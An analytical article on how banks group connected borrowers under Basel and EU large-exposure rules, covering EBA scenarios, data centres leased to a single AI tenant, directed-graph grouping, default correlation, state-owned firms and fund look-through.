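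Sometimes the borrowers' shared source of funding is the bank applying the test. The Basel and American criteria do not mention this case, and both are based on what would happen if the source of funding defaulted, which is of little use when that source is the bank itself. EU law does require banks to consider the risks from significant funding that they provide themselves, and the EBA explains how with two scenarios.

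In the first, labelled E 5, a bank is the only lender to three ordinary customers. The bank does not group them, because they could borrow elsewhere soon enough and at a bearable cost.

Scenario E 6 involves conduits, companies that typically buy assets such as unpaid invoices and pay for them by selling short-term debt to investors. When the debt falls due, a conduit repays it by selling new debt. The bank that sponsors the conduit promises to lend it money if investors stop buying its debt.

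Suppose the example bank has an exposure of 100 to each of three conduits through such promises, and a rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble. Investors were relying on the bank's support, so they stop buying debt from all three conduits. All three then ask the bank for money at once, just when it is weakest. The EBA therefore requires the bank to treat them as a group with a total exposure of 300, which is 50 over the cap, even if the conduits' assets are excellent and varied.

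Several respondents objected that a bank cannot be the link between its own clients, because it may disregard its own insolvency when it applies the limit. One argued that the conduits' main funding came from investors and that the bank's promise was only a fallback. On this view, the conduits shared only a market, which is not enough to make them a group.

The EBA agreed that a bank may disregard its own insolvency, but said the scenario concerns a troubled bank that is still in business. It added that it was asking banks to connect only the conduits that rely on the same sponsor, not every conduit in the market.

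That answer is convincing about the link between the conduits but less so about the loss. A bank that has to lend 300 to conduits holding good invoices will probably get most of the money back. Its immediate problem is finding the cash, which the 25% cap was not designed to address.

Shared guarantors raise a similar problem. In 2016 the EBA asked whether banks should group unrelated borrowers whose debts all have the same guarantor. Almost everyone who answered said no, arguing that the borrowers were unlikely to default together and that trouble at the guarantor would not normally harm them. Some added that small countries have few guarantors, so the rule would penalise their borrowers. The EBA did not add the case to its list, because the European Commission was already proposing to make banks count such loans as exposures to the guarantor, as Basel does. The cap would then cover these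 loans without banks having to group the borrowers.

### Data centres with a single tenant

The boom in building data centres for AI has created many borrowers that resemble the landlord. A developer often sets up a separate company for each data centre. That company borrows to build the centre, leases it to an AI or cloud company for many years, and repays the loan from the rent.

Bonds and loans issued for AI infrastructure between January and late July 2026 totaled $334.5 billion, almost twice the total for all of 2025, according to 中财网's *香港数据中心贷款出售案 凸显银行融资上限* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. Place (2026), in *AI might be in its bubble phase. How exposed are banks?*, warns that losses on this lending could spread from the banks to the rest of the economy. It can also be hard to see who bears the risk. International Banker's *Financing the AI Boom* (2026) describes creditors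 who want a clearer picture of the links among cloud companies, banks, insurers, project companies and private lenders.

Suppose the example bank has lent 90 to each of three data-centre companies. They have different owners, but all three lease their entire building to the same AI company, to which the bank has lent nothing. Each gets all its income from that tenant, which exceeds Basel's 50% threshold. All three expect to repay their loans from this rent and have no other income, so they also meet the fourth Basel criterion. Under the EBA's guidance, the bank must group clients that it knows depend on the same party, even if it has no exposure to that party. Unless the companies could replace their tenant, their loans therefore count as one exposure of 270, which breaches the cap.

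Legal protection against a developer's bankruptcy does not help here, because the risk comes from the tenant. The tenant's credit rating does not help either, because the limit does not depend on credit quality.

How fast a data centre could find another tenant depends on the site. *Data centre lenders tighten scrutiny as Asia's power constraints bite* (Asthana, 2026) reports that the availability of power and the quality of tenants' commitments are becoming decisive for lenders. A building with a secure power supply in a region where power is scarce should attract other tenants, but one designed around a single company's equipment may need expensive changes before anyone else can use it.

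The rent a replacement tenant pays matters as much as how quickly it moves in. Suppose each data-centre company receives 15 a year in rent, pays the bank 11 and spends 1 on upkeep. It needs at least 12, so it can accept a rent up to 20% lower. A tenant that offers 30% less is not an adequate replacement, even if it moves in the next day.

The chance of finding new tenants also depends on why the AI company fails. Its competitors may want its data centres if it was badly run, but they will be trying to get rid of space themselves if demand for AI computing has collapsed. The three borrowers would lose their income if their shared tenant failed for any reason, so the bank can't treat them as separate merely by arguing that a collapse in demand would be a sector-wide shock, which the grouping rules leave out. On the Basel and EU criteria, the bank should group them unless it has good evidence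 that other tenants would take the buildings at close to the current rent after such a failure.

The American test will rarely apply to these loans. A bank with Tier 1 capital of $200 billion does not have to investigate until its exposure to one counterparty exceeds $10 billion. In July 2026 DayOne Data Centers was expected to receive a $7 billion loan, which according to 中财网 would be the largest in Asia's data center sector. Even if one such bank made the whole loan, it would not have to check whether DayOne depended on the same customers as its other borrowers.

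Banks are already trying to limit their lending to data centres, mostly by other means. In July 2026 Crédit Agricole was trying to sell about $19 million of its share in a Hong Kong data-centre loan because it had reached its own cap on the sector, 中财网 reported. Morgan Stanley was considering ways to pass some of its data-centre risk to other investors. Barclays judged that many banks were struggling to keep up with the growth of data centres in Asia and would become more selective, according to PostToday's *สินเชื่อ Data Center เอเชียชนเพดาน แบงก์จ่อคัดกรองลูกค้าเข้มข้น* (2026), a Thai news report.

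A sector-wide cap limits total exposure but does not show how much of it depends on one tenant. The asset manager Voya Financial has limited its holdings tied to large technology companies' long-term contracts for AI infrastructure, which is closer to grouping by tenant.

EconoTimes' *ECB Considers Review of Banks’ Data Center Lending Risks* (2026) reported in November that officials at the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, were considering a review of data-centre lending. Inspectors might examine banks' cash-flow estimates, collateral valuations and provisions for defaults. The cash-flow estimates should show how much of each borrower's income comes from a single tenant.

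No bank or supervisor seems to have published a decision on whether data-centre companies with the same tenant form one group. Supervisors do not normally publish the large exposures that banks report to them, so some banks may already be grouping these loans.

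## How are chains and overlapping links turned into groups?

Suppose a seat maker depends on a car maker for its sales. The seat maker owns a foam factory, and an investment company owns the seat maker. A bank that has lent to all four may know about every link and still not know whether it has one exposure, two or four.

As the EBA points out, the Basel standard does not cover how control and dependence combine, but EU law does, in Article 3 of the European Commission's regulation. The EBA illustrates the rules with small diagrams that it calls scenarios. It kept these in its guidelines because, as it explained in *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on the identification of a group* (2022), a legal text of this kind cannot contain examples.

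The procedure has three steps:

1. Find the control groups. The bank puts each parent together with the companies it controls, directly or through other companies.
2. Look for dependence. The bank asks which borrowers would have trouble repaying if some other party got into difficulties. It has to ask this even about borrowers that already belong to a control group.
3. Follow the trouble. The bank works out who would suffer if a given party failed, who would suffer as a result of that, and so on until the trouble stops spreading.

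The bank then adds up its exposures to everyone affected and compares the total with the cap.

Looking for control first makes sense because it can reveal dependence that the bank would otherwise miss. Suppose a parts supplier sells 30% of its output to each of two van makers and could survive losing either one, so it doesn't depend on either alone. But if the same parent controls both van makers, the supplier could lose 60% of its sales when that parent fails.

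### Groups formed by dependence alone

In the EBA's scenario E 1, three borrowers depend on a fourth. Suppose the example bank, with its cap of 250, has lent 100 to a car maker and 60 to each of three suppliers that depend on it. The EBA requires a single group of all four, with a total of 280, which is over the cap. The bank may not form three groups of 160, each with the car maker and one supplier. Although the suppliers do not depend on each other, they would all be in trouble if the car maker failed.

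Scenario E 2 is the same, except that the bank has lent nothing to the car maker. The three suppliers still form a group, like the data-centre companies that share a tenant, but the total is now 180. A respondent to the EBA's 2022 consultation asked what happens if only one client depends on an outsider. The EBA replied that banks do not report group members to which they have no exposure. In practice that leaves one client, so the bank has no other exposure to add to that client's.

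Dependence can also run in a chain, as in scenario E 4. Suppose a seat maker depends on a car maker, a foam maker on the seat maker, and a chemicals firm on the foam maker. The bank has lent 70 to each of the four. Pairing each firm with the next would produce three groups of 140, each well within the cap. The EBA considers this inappropriate and requires one group of 280, because trouble at the car maker could spread along the chain to the chemicals firm.

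### One borrower in two groups

In Scenario E 3, a borrower depends on two firms that have no connection to each other. Suppose a caterer runs the canteens of a hospital company and a private college, and could not repay its loan if it lost either contract. The bank has lent 100 to the hospital company, 110 to the college and 145 to the caterer.

The caterer belongs to two groups. Its group with the hospital company totals 245, which is within the cap, but its group with the college totals 255, which is 5 over. The bank does not have to put all three in one group, because trouble would not spread between the hospital company and the college.

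Some respondents to the EBA's 2016 consultation objected that this approach counts the same loan twice. The EBA answered that it is normal for a client to appear in several groups if it forms a single risk with members of each, and that the limit applies to each group separately.

The EBA is right to count the caterer's loan in both groups, because the failure of either the hospital company or the college would endanger it. The bank has 245 at risk if the hospital company fails and 255 at risk if the college fails. The rule doesn't require the bank to add these figures together. If both firms failed, the bank could lose 355, which includes the caterer's loan once.

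A bank that put each borrower in only one group would get the wrong answer. If it grouped the caterer with the hospital company, its totals would be 245 and 110, and it would miss the breach. If it grouped all three together, the total would be 355 and it would need to cut its lending by 105, although no single failure could cost it 355. With overlapping groups, it needs to cut only 5, from either the college's loan or the caterer's.

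The respondents had a better point about record-keeping. They warned that counting a client in more than one group would affect how banks monitor their exposures, and could make it unclear which parent company's credit rating to assign to the client. Adding up all the groups in a bank's reports will also give a total larger than the bank's actual lending. These are reasons to keep a separate list of individual loans, but they don't justify leaving the caterer out of a group.

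### Down to subsidiaries, but not always up to owners

Groups become harder to draw when a company in one corporate family depends on a company in another. The EBA's most developed scenarios involve seven companies, which might look like this:

| Company | Business | Controlled by | Bank's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vehicle group | – | 70 |
| A1 | Van maker | A | 40 |
| A2 | Car maker | A | 50 |
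| B | Investment company | – | 90 |
| B1 | Seat maker | B | 70 |
| B2 | Foam factory | B1 | 20 |
| B3 | Textile mill | B1 | 10 |

If the two families have no dealings with each other, the bank has one control group of 160 and another of 190. Both are within the cap of 250.

Now suppose B1 sells nearly all its seats to A2 and could not find another buyer in time. If A gets into trouble, it will probably take cash out of A2. A2 then stops paying for seats, and B1 falls behind on its loan. The bank therefore has to add B1 to A's group.

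It must also add B2 and B3, because the EBA assumes that B1 would in turn take money out of its own subsidiaries. A's group now comes to 260, which breaches the cap by 10 (scenario C/E 3).

B stays out of A's group, because an owner is not usually liable for its subsidiary's debts. B still heads its own group of 190, because its failure would harm B1, B2 and B3. Those three companies are therefore in both groups.

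The bank could get back under the cap by reducing its lending to any member of A's group by 10. That includes the van maker A1, even though A1 has never bought a seat from B1. Reducing its lending to B would not help.

The simpler scenario C/E 1 leaves out B2 and B3. With the same loans, A's group comes to 230 and B's to 160. The EBA uses this case to rule out the shortcut of forming three small groups: A's family, A2 with B1, and B with B1. None of these groups would show that trouble at A could reach B1.

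Trouble spreads up to B only if B depends on B1, as in scenario C/E 4. Suppose B owes 10 a year in interest and pays it from dividends, receiving 14 from B1 and 6 from other investments. Without B1 it could not pay, so B joins A's group, which then includes all seven companies and has a total of 350. If the other investments paid 12 a year, B could pay without B1 and would stay out of the group. B can also depend on B1 through a guarantee, even if it earns plenty elsewhere, if it has guaranteed B1's loans and could not afford to repay them.

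Dependence can also be mutual, as in scenario C/E 2. Suppose A2 could not build cars without B1's seats, while B does not depend on B1. Trouble at B would then spread through B1 to A2, so A2 joins B's group and raises the group's total from 190 to 240. A and A1 do not join, because A owns A2 and nothing suggests that A depends on A2.

### How Article 3 puts this into law

Under Article 3, a control group and an outsider connected to any of its members by economic dependence form a single risk. If the outsider belongs to another group, the companies that it controls or that depend on it are included too. An owner such as B is normally left out, because it is included only if it depends on the company it owns.

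The first paragraph does not specify which side must depend on the other. Read literally, it could put A2 in B's group merely because B1 depends on A2, even though trouble at B would not harm A2. However, the second paragraph refers to the outsider as "that economically dependent person", which suggests that the outsider must be the dependent one, and the EBA's scenarios follow this reading.

The preamble has a similar problem. One sentence calls for "one overall group" when members of different control groups are linked by dependence, which might seem to include B. But the next sentence leaves B out, listing only the control group, anyone who depends on it, and anyone those dependent parties control.

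As with the other two articles, a bank can still show in exceptional cases that no single risk exists.

### Would an owner come to the rescue?

An owner may pay a subsidiary's debts even when it does not have to. Two respondents in 2016 said that an owner and its subsidiary will support each other in distress. If B spent its own cash to save its subsidiary B1, B could get into trouble even though it had not depended on B1.

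A respondent in 2022 drew the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour, arguing that banks should consider the support a subsidiary might get from its group. That support would presumably make a subsidiary like B1 less dependent on its customers. The EBA replied only that banks must also assess whether trouble would spread upwards.

That reply is brief but makes sense. A rescue would protect the loan to B1 at B's expense, so the bank must check whether B could afford it before counting on B's help. If B has ample cash, B1 may be safe and the link to A2 may not matter. If attempting the rescue would ruin B, the bank should include B in the group as well. The regulation doesn't mention voluntary rescues, but its list of dependencies is open-ended, so a bank can do this.

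### The same rule as a directed graph

All the scenarios can be restated as one rule about a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Neither the EBA nor the Commission states the rule this way, but it gives the same groups and is easier to apply to a new case.

A diagram of the links has a point for every party, whether or not the bank has lent to it, and an arrow from X to Y if trouble at X would probably cause trouble at Y. For control, the arrow runs from the owner to the company. For dependence, it runs from the party relied upon to the party that relies on it.

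For any party s, let R(s) be the set containing s and every party that a path of arrows from s leads to. Let E(j) be the bank's exposure to party j, which is zero if j is not a client, and let L be the cap. The rule is then:

For every s, the sum of E(j) over all j in R(s) must be no more than L.

For the seven companies, the sums are as follows.

| Where trouble starts | Families unconnected | B1 depends on A2 | B also depends on B1 |
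|---|---|---|---|
| A | 160 | 260 | 350 |
| A1 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| A2 | 50 | 150 | 240 |
| B | 190 | 190 | 190 |
| B1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| B2 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The bank does not need to check every row. Trouble at A would reach every company that trouble at A2 would reach, so A's total is never smaller than A2's. In the first two columns, the bank needs only the totals for A and B. In the last column, it needs only A's total, which includes every company.

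A starting point counts even if it is not a client of the bank. In scenario E 2, the bank has no exposure to the car maker, but the arrows from the car maker lead to all three suppliers. Likewise, a parent company that has borrowed nothing from the bank is still a starting point for its two subsidiaries.

The graph also shows that borrowers can't be sorted into non-overlapping groups, because most of these links run one way. Trouble at A reaches B1, and so does trouble at B, but trouble at A does not reach B. B1 therefore belongs with both A and B, while A and B must be kept apart, which is possible only if groups overlap. Non-overlapping groups would work if every arrow had a matching arrow in the other direction, since any two parties would then have either the same set R or sets with no members in common.

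Clustering programs often ignore the direction of the arrows and put everything with any connection into one cluster. Here, such a program would produce a group of 350 as soon as B1 depended on A2, whether or not B depended on B1. It would overstate the largest loss from a single failure by 90.

Article 3 does not spell out every longer path, but they can be traced on the graph. Suppose B depends on B1 and also owns a hotel company. Trouble at A would reach B through B1, and B would then probably take cash out of the hotel company. The hotel company therefore belongs in A's group, even though it has no connection with cars. This agrees with the EBA's general principle that trouble spreads down from any dependent company that heads a control group.

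The bank has to adjust the graph for the parts supplier, which sells 30% of its output to each of two van makers with the same parent. The supplier could survive losing either customer, so the bank draws no arrow to it from either van maker. It has to draw an arrow directly from the parent to the supplier, because the supplier would lose both customers only if the parent failed.

### How far should a bank follow a chain?

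Each arrow means that trouble is "likely" to spread from one firm to the next, but it may still be unlikely to reach the end of the chain. Suppose each firm in the chain from the car maker to the chemicals firm has a 60% chance of getting into trouble if the one before it does. If the car maker fails, the chance of trouble is 60% for the seat maker, 36% for the foam maker and about 22% for the chemicals firm.

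The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision defines counterparties as dependent if one's problems would be likely to cause difficulties for the others "as a result". If "likely" means more than 50%, and the bank measures that probability from where the trouble starts, the car maker's group would include only the seat maker. The chain would split into three pairs, which is the result the EBA rejects in scenario E 4. So the EBA must be judging each link separately.

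This cautious choice can produce groups whose members would rarely all fail together. It is still easier to defend than multiplying the chances of trouble spreading across each link, because banks can only guess at those chances and the product of three guesses is too unreliable to use. A bank with good evidence that the chemicals firm would survive can use the exception for cases where no single risk exists.

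Banks worried about the size of these groups from the start. One respondent in 2016 thought combining control with dependence would create very large groups that lawmakers had not intended. Another respondent warned in *Response to consultation on the scope of the draft Guidelines* that linking the two "in a prescriptive and mechanical manner" could have far-reaching results. The EBA answered that a group ends where one borrower's financial problems would no longer spread to the next.

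The rule about owners does much to keep groups small. If a subsidiary's trouble always spread up to its owner, a single dependent subsidiary would merge two corporate families. Under the actual rule, the bank in the example has groups of 260 and 190, which become one group of 350 only if B itself depends on B1.

More than half of those who answered the EBA's question on this subject in 2016 opposed any combination of control links and economic dependence links. They argued that the two are fundamentally different. They also pointed out that EU law defines economic dependence as a link between clients "between whom there is no relationship of control", and took this to mean that the two tests produce separate groups.

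The EBA replied that the definition covers clients who meet "any" of its conditions, and that control is a very strong form of dependence. It said the narrower reading could lead to "prudential absurdities", meaning artificially small groups. The example of the seven companies supports this view. If the bank kept the two kinds of link apart, it would have a control group of 160 for A and a dependence group of 120 for A2 and B1, and would not identify the 260 it could lose if A failed.

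The 2009 guidelines from the EBA's predecessor were less explicit on this point. According to the EBA, their open wording had led to the misconception that banks should normally keep controlled and dependent companies in separate groups and combine them only as an exception.

One respondent proposed saving work by finding the control groups first, then checking for dependence only among borrowers outside them. The bank would then miss dependence that links one control group to another. B1 already belongs to B's control group, so the bank would never check whether B1 depends on A2, and A's group would stay at 160.

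The full procedure is more demanding. The EBF, which represents European banks, called Article 3 challenging because banks need detailed information to identify dependence between subsidiaries and may be unable to get it. Two respondents in 2022 said the rules were clear for simple groups but that most cases in large groups are not straightforward.

### State-owned companies

EU law makes an exception to these rules for companies that a central government owns or is otherwise connected with. Normally they would all form one group headed by the government, but a bank may instead form a separate group for each company directly below the government and include the government in every one.

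Suppose the example bank has lent 100 to a state railway, 90 to a state power company and 80 to the post office. Loans to the government itself are normally exempt from the cap, but these three loans total 270 and would breach it if counted as one group. Under the exception, the bank counts them as three separate groups of 100, 90 and 80. The railway's own subsidiaries must stay in the railway's group, because the exception applies only at the level directly below the government. Some regional and local governments also qualify.

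The bank still has to look for links between the companies. If trouble at the power company would stop the railway from repaying, the two also form a group of 190 that excludes the government.

The 2009 guidelines, in a passage one respondent quoted to the EBA in 2016, treated state entities separately because a government does not necessarily have to put more money into a state entity that fails, and can raise the revenue if it chooses to. That is a good reason to think that trouble at the railway would not spread to the government. It does not explain why a government in financial trouble would leave the railway's cash alone, when the rules assume that any other owner would take it.

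## Why are borrowers who share only a region, sector or market left ungrouped?

Suppose the example bank has lent 90 to each of three apple growers in the same valley. A late frost could ruin all three and cost the bank 270, more than its cap of 250. The bank may still count the growers as three separate counterparties. If they all sold their apples to one cider maker and could find no other buyer, the bank would have to group them.

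Under the preamble to the European Commission's regulation, borrowers should not form a group if their only link is dependence on common geographical or sectoral factors. Growers in the same valley who also share a sole buyer are still connected, through the buyer. The Basel definition has no equivalent sentence, but Pozdyshev and colleagues describe the standard as covering only the default of a counterparty or a connected group, and leaving regional and sectoral concentrations to other rules.

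The EBA justifies leaving these borrowers ungrouped by distinguishing two kinds of risk. Idiosyncratic risk is specific to particular clients and spreads through a relationship to someone who would otherwise have been unaffected. Sectoral or geographical risk comes from an external factor that affects every firm in the sector or region in the same way. The distinction goes back to the since-repealed *Guidelines on the implementation of the revised large exposures regime* (2009), issued by the EBA's predecessor, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS). Banks had complained that the draft guidelines did not clearly separate the two risks, according to CEBS's *Feedback document to the CP26 on large exposures* (2009).

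This explanation does not quite fit the rules. When the cider maker fails, the three growers suffer from a common cause, just as they do in a frost, and they don't harm each other in either case. The difference is that the cider maker is a party, and on the directed graph described earlier, trouble can start only at a person or company, not at the weather, the price of apples or the interest rate. If the bank added a point for frost, with an arrow to each grower, the total would be 270, which is over the cap.

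### One group for the whole valley

The best argument for the exclusion is practical. Suppose the example bank lends only in the valley, and its loans, which total 12,000, all depend on the apple harvest. If that shared dependence connected the borrowers, the bank would have a single exposure of 12,000. To meet the cap, it would have to cut its lending by 98% or raise its Tier 1 capital from 1,000 to 48,000, four times the amount it lends.

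No local bank could operate under a rule that grouped borrowers only because they shared a region, sector or market. The EBA points out that, because these borrowers are left ungrouped, the grouping rules affect a bank confined to one region or industry no more than any other bank. Pozdyshev and colleagues note that some banks are concentrated because the economies they work in are not diversified, so they may have few other kinds of borrower. It would also be hard to know where to stop grouping, since all the firms in a country share its currency and interest rates.

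But the risk this exclusion leaves out can be large enough to destroy a bank. Suppose the valley bank has made 1,200 loans of 10, each only 1% of its Tier 1 capital. In nine years out of ten, 1% of the growers default. In the tenth, a severe frost raises that to 11%, so the average is 2% a year. Apart from the effect of the weather, defaults are independent, and the bank recovers nothing on the loans that default.

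The bank loses about 120 in an ordinary year and about 1,320, which is more than all its capital, in a frost year. It therefore has roughly a one-in-ten chance of becoming insolvent each year without coming close to the limit.

Comparing borrowers two at a time would not reveal this. The chance that a given pair of growers both default in the same year is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.11², or 0.13%. Dividing that by the 2% chance that the first defaults gives a 6.5% chance that the second does too. That is too low to call "likely", so no pair of growers would meet the test for dependence. AI agents that run on the same model could similarly fail together, even if they never deal with each other.

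The example shows that the bank needs some protection besides the 25% cap, but not that the cap should apply to the valley as a whole.

### Leaving it to the supervisor

That protection is supposed to come from Pillar 2 of the Basel framework, under which supervisors can ask a bank for extra capital. A supervisor who knew about the frosts could make the valley bank hold an extra 500, enough to survive most frost years. Unlike a fixed cap, this lets the bank keep lending to growers.

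Practice on such extra capital differs between countries, so two identical valley banks on either side of a border could end up with very different amounts of it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sees the same drawback in using extra capital for large single borrowers.

For one sector, shadow banking, the EU already uses a middle course between a 25% cap and no cap. Shadow banking entities are firms that do bank-like business outside bank regulation. The EBA's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards on the identification of a group of connected clients* (2022) points out that a bank with exposures to several unconnected entities of this kind must still limit the total, and that the bank sets this limit itself as part of its risk management. Crédit Agricole's cap on data-centre lending is similar.

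A second limit of this kind would suit the valley bank better than grouping its borrowers, because the bank could base it on how many growers are likely to fail in a bad year. But a bank can set its own limit too high.

The Basel standard also leaves some market risks uncapped, such as a concentration in one commodity or currency. If a bank holds copper and the price collapses, it loses money even though no counterparty has defaulted.

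### Association or causation?

The Basel criterion on linked defaults covers borrowers whose insolvencies or defaults are likely to be "associated with" each other, while the EU's version requires one borrower's default to be likely to "result in" another's.

Suppose two heavily indebted growers have neighbouring orchards in the coldest part of a valley. Little except a severe frost could make either of them default, and such a frost would usually ruin both. Their defaults are associated, but neither would cause the other. Taken alone, the Basel criterion would connect them, while the EU entry would not.

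The difference is probably smaller in practice. The general Basel definition requires that one party get into difficulties "as a result" of the other's problems, and the seven criteria are meant to help a bank establish this. A bank applying the Basel standard could therefore treat an association as a reason to look for a causal link, and keep the growers separate if it found nothing connecting them but the frost.

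If the only aim is to limit the bank's loss, association is a better test than causation. The bank loses both loans whether one grower ruined the other or a frost ruined both. A rule that requires causation will leave some equally dangerous pairs ungrouped.

One practical advantage of causation is that it gives the links between borrowers a direction, which the bank needs to draw the right groups. In the earlier example, defaults at the caterer would be associated with defaults at both the hospital company and the college. A bank that grouped borrowers by association alone would put all three in one group of 355, although no single failure could cost it that much.

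The other advantage of looking for dependence is that a bank can check for it by reading the borrowers' contracts and accounts. To measure an association, the bank would need a record of defaults, and two borrowers that are still in business have usually never defaulted.

European supervisors once told banks to group some borrowers because of what they had in common. Under the 2009 guidelines, banks that invested in conduits, the vehicles that fund themselves with short-term debt, were to group them if there was a risk of contagion or "synchronic risk". Synchronic risk could come from sources such as a shared investment adviser or similar underlying assets. For example, two conduits that own the same kind of mortgages could fail in the same month even if they had no direct connection to each other.

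The EBA's 2022 list of situations to check keeps shared funding, similar structures and reliance on commitments from one source, but drops shared advisers and similar assets. Dropping them makes the guidance more consistent with the exclusion of common factors, but also removes a useful warning for banks.

### Connected or not, with nothing in between

Whatever the rule's wording, a bank must add two exposures together in full or not at all, even though the link between the borrowers can be of any strength.

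Suppose two borrowers each have a 2% chance of defaulting this year. If they are independent, the chance that both default is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. If they always default together, the chance is 2%, or 50 times as high.

For anything in between, let p be each borrower's chance of default and ρ the default correlation, which is 0 for independent borrowers and 1 for fully linked ones. The chance that both default is then

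p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that both borrowers default if they are independent, and the second is the amount the correlation adds. With p = 2% and ρ = 0.1, the total is 0.04% + 0.196% = 0.236%. Even this weak correlation makes a double default almost six times as likely as for independent borrowers.

Suppose the example bank has lent 150 to each borrower and would recover nothing from a default.

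| | Independent | Correlation of 0.1 | Fully linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing 300 | 0.04% | 0.236% | 2% |
| Chance of losing 150 | 3.92% | 3.528% | 0% |
| Chance of losing nothing | 96.04% | 96.236% | 98% |
| Expected loss | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Largest exposure under the cap | 150 | 150 | 300 |

The expected loss is the same in all three cases, because the link does not change either borrower's chance of default. It only makes the losses more likely to occur together. A bank that sets its interest rates to cover average losses would charge the same in each case and might not notice the difference.

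The last row shows how abruptly the treatment changes. If one borrower defaults, the chance that the other does too is p + ρ(1 − p). At a correlation of 0.1 that is 11.8%, well short of "likely". If "likely" means more than 50%, the bank must group the borrowers only when the correlation exceeds about 0.49. A bank with two exposures of 150 therefore complies at a correlation of 0.48 but is in breach at 0.5, where they count as one exposure of 300, although the risk is nearly the same.

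(The rules actually refer to repayment difficulties, which are more common than default, but the same jump occurs wherever the line is drawn.)

A graded rule could avoid the jump by counting part of the second loan. At a correlation of 0.1, for instance, the bank might count 150 + 0.1 × 150 = 165. But the bank would need to know the correlation, which is hard to estimate because double defaults are rare. Even a bank with 1,000 similar pairs of borrowers should expect only about 2.4 double defaults a year at that correlation, compared with 0.4 if the borrowers were independent. For a single pair, the bank would have to rely on a model, and the Basel Committee wanted to keep models out of the limit.

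A partial count would also understate the possible loss, since the bank would record 165 but could still lose 300. The all-or-nothing rule is crude, but it is the better choice for a backstop, provided something else deals with the many weak correlations it ignores.

### Do companies bring each other down?

How much the exclusion matters depends on why companies default at the same time. The grouping rules address the main danger if companies mostly cause each other's defaults, but they leave out much of the danger if the defaults mostly come from shared recessions and price falls.

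*Common Failings* (Das, Duffie, Kapadia and Saita, 2007) tested whether known common causes could explain the clustering of defaults among American companies between 1979 and 2004. It estimated each company's risk of default from the company's finances and share price, interest rates and the stock market. It then divided the period into stretches that each had the same expected number of defaults, based on those estimates.

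If nothing outside the model linked the companies, the number of defaults should have varied from one period to the next only by chance, but it varied more than that. The extra clustering could have come from contagion, where one company's default harms another, or from a common cause missing from the model. The test could not distinguish between the two.

Even the extra clustering is open to dispute. *Correlation in Corporate Defaults* (Lando and Nielsen, 2010) examined nearly the same defaults with a different model of each company's risk and found no statistically significant excess. It also looked for signs that defaults had weakened other companies' finances and found none.

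*Exploring the Sources of Default Clustering* (Azizpour, Giesecke and Schwenkler, 2018) found strong evidence of contagion in American defaults. Its model included known common causes, a hidden common cause and contagion. Common causes alone could not explain the clustering, but all three factors together left no significant part of it unexplained. However, the model describes the default rate of the whole economy, so a bank cannot use it to identify which of its borrowers might cause which others to default.

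Evidence on individual links is more useful for that purpose. *Trade Credit and the Propagation of Corporate Failure* (Jacobson and von Schedvin, 2015) used Swedish records of what bankrupt companies owed their suppliers. The more a supplier lost on a failed customer, the more likely it was to go bankrupt. Both the unpaid bills and the lost sales contributed, which supports the EU's decision to list receivables and output as separate grounds for grouping.

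*Credit Shock Propagation Along Supply Chains* (Ağca, Babich, Birge and Wu, 2022) examines the price of insurance against companies' defaults. When the price jumped for one company, it rose more for that company's suppliers and customers than for other companies in the same industry.

These last two studies provide good support for grouping borrowers that trade heavily with each other. But none of the research shows that common causes are unimportant. Even the model that gave the strongest evidence of contagion could not explain when companies default without them.

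### Borrowers linked only through a government

Under the Basel standard, a bank need not group two firms that are controlled by or economically dependent on an exempt government if nothing else connects them. This is an exception, because a government is a party and so, by the reasoning in the cider maker example, should connect the firms that depend on it.

The exception covers private firms as well as state-owned ones. Suppose the example bank has lent 90 to each of three road builders whose only customer is the transport ministry. Because that customer is part of the government, the bank has three separate exposures of 90. If it were a private company that the builders could not replace, the bank would have a single exposure of 270, which is over the cap.

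CEBS argued in 2009 that the risk of lending to one state-owned firm is normally unrelated to the risk of lending to another. It limited its exemption to firms owned by governments whose debt requires no capital under the standard rules. It explained that default by such a government is "outside the scope of the risks" that the large-exposures regime addresses. This explanation defines the regime's scope, but it does not show that the firms would survive if the government ran out of money.

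Some respondents wanted the exemption to cover all governments, because a fall in a government's credit rating might otherwise force banks to group its state-owned firms. CEBS refused, a little over two years before Greece restructured its government debt. The wider exemption would have let banks keep these firms ungrouped just as the firms' shared dependence on the government was becoming more dangerous.

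The EU's current version leaves the choice to the bank, which may use the exception for some firms and not for others. In the earlier example, a bank lends 100 to a state railway, 90 to a power company and 80 to the post office. It can put the railway in a group of its own with the government and keep the power company and the post office together in another, with 170 between them, or it can separate all three. The links between the firms are the same in both cases, so the grouping can't be a finding about risk.

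Exempting government bonds from the 25% cap is a policy choice made for practical reasons. Banks need assets they can sell quickly and governments need buyers for their bonds, and the cap would interfere with both. Banks must still report exempt exposures of 10% of Tier 1 capital or more, so supervisors can see how large they are.

Large holdings of government bonds can also cause a bank to fail even when no government defaults. Pozdyshev and colleagues recall that several mid-sized American banks failed in March 2023, after interest rates had risen. The banks had relied on large uninsured deposits and concentrated their assets in long-term fixed-rate securities, particularly government bonds.

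## What happens when a bank cannot see who is behind an investment?

A bank can add up its exposures to connected borrowers only if it knows who the borrowers are. When it buys a share of an investment fund, the fund's manager chooses which companies get the money, and the bank may already have lent to some of them. The same problem arises with securitisations, in which a vehicle like the car lender's buys loans and sells bonds.

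The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision requires banks to "look through" investment vehicles, which means treating money invested in a vehicle as exposure to the borrowers behind it. Otherwise, the Committee warned in 2013, a bank could easily avoid the cap by investing in several vehicles with identical assets.

### Looking through a fund

Suppose the example bank, with Tier 1 capital of 1,000 and a cap of 250, owns 10% of a fund worth 600. Its share is worth 60. The fund has invested 200 in firm P, 100 in firm Q and 15 in each of 20 other firms. The bank therefore has 20 at risk with P, 10 with Q and 1.5 with each of the others.

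The bank must look through the fund to any borrower to which the fund exposes it by at least 0.25% of its Tier 1 capital, or 2.5. It therefore adds 20 to its exposure to P and 10 to its exposure to Q. It may treat the small holdings, which total 30, as an exposure to the fund as a separate counterparty. If the bank has also lent 235 directly to P, its exposure to P is 255, which breaches the cap.

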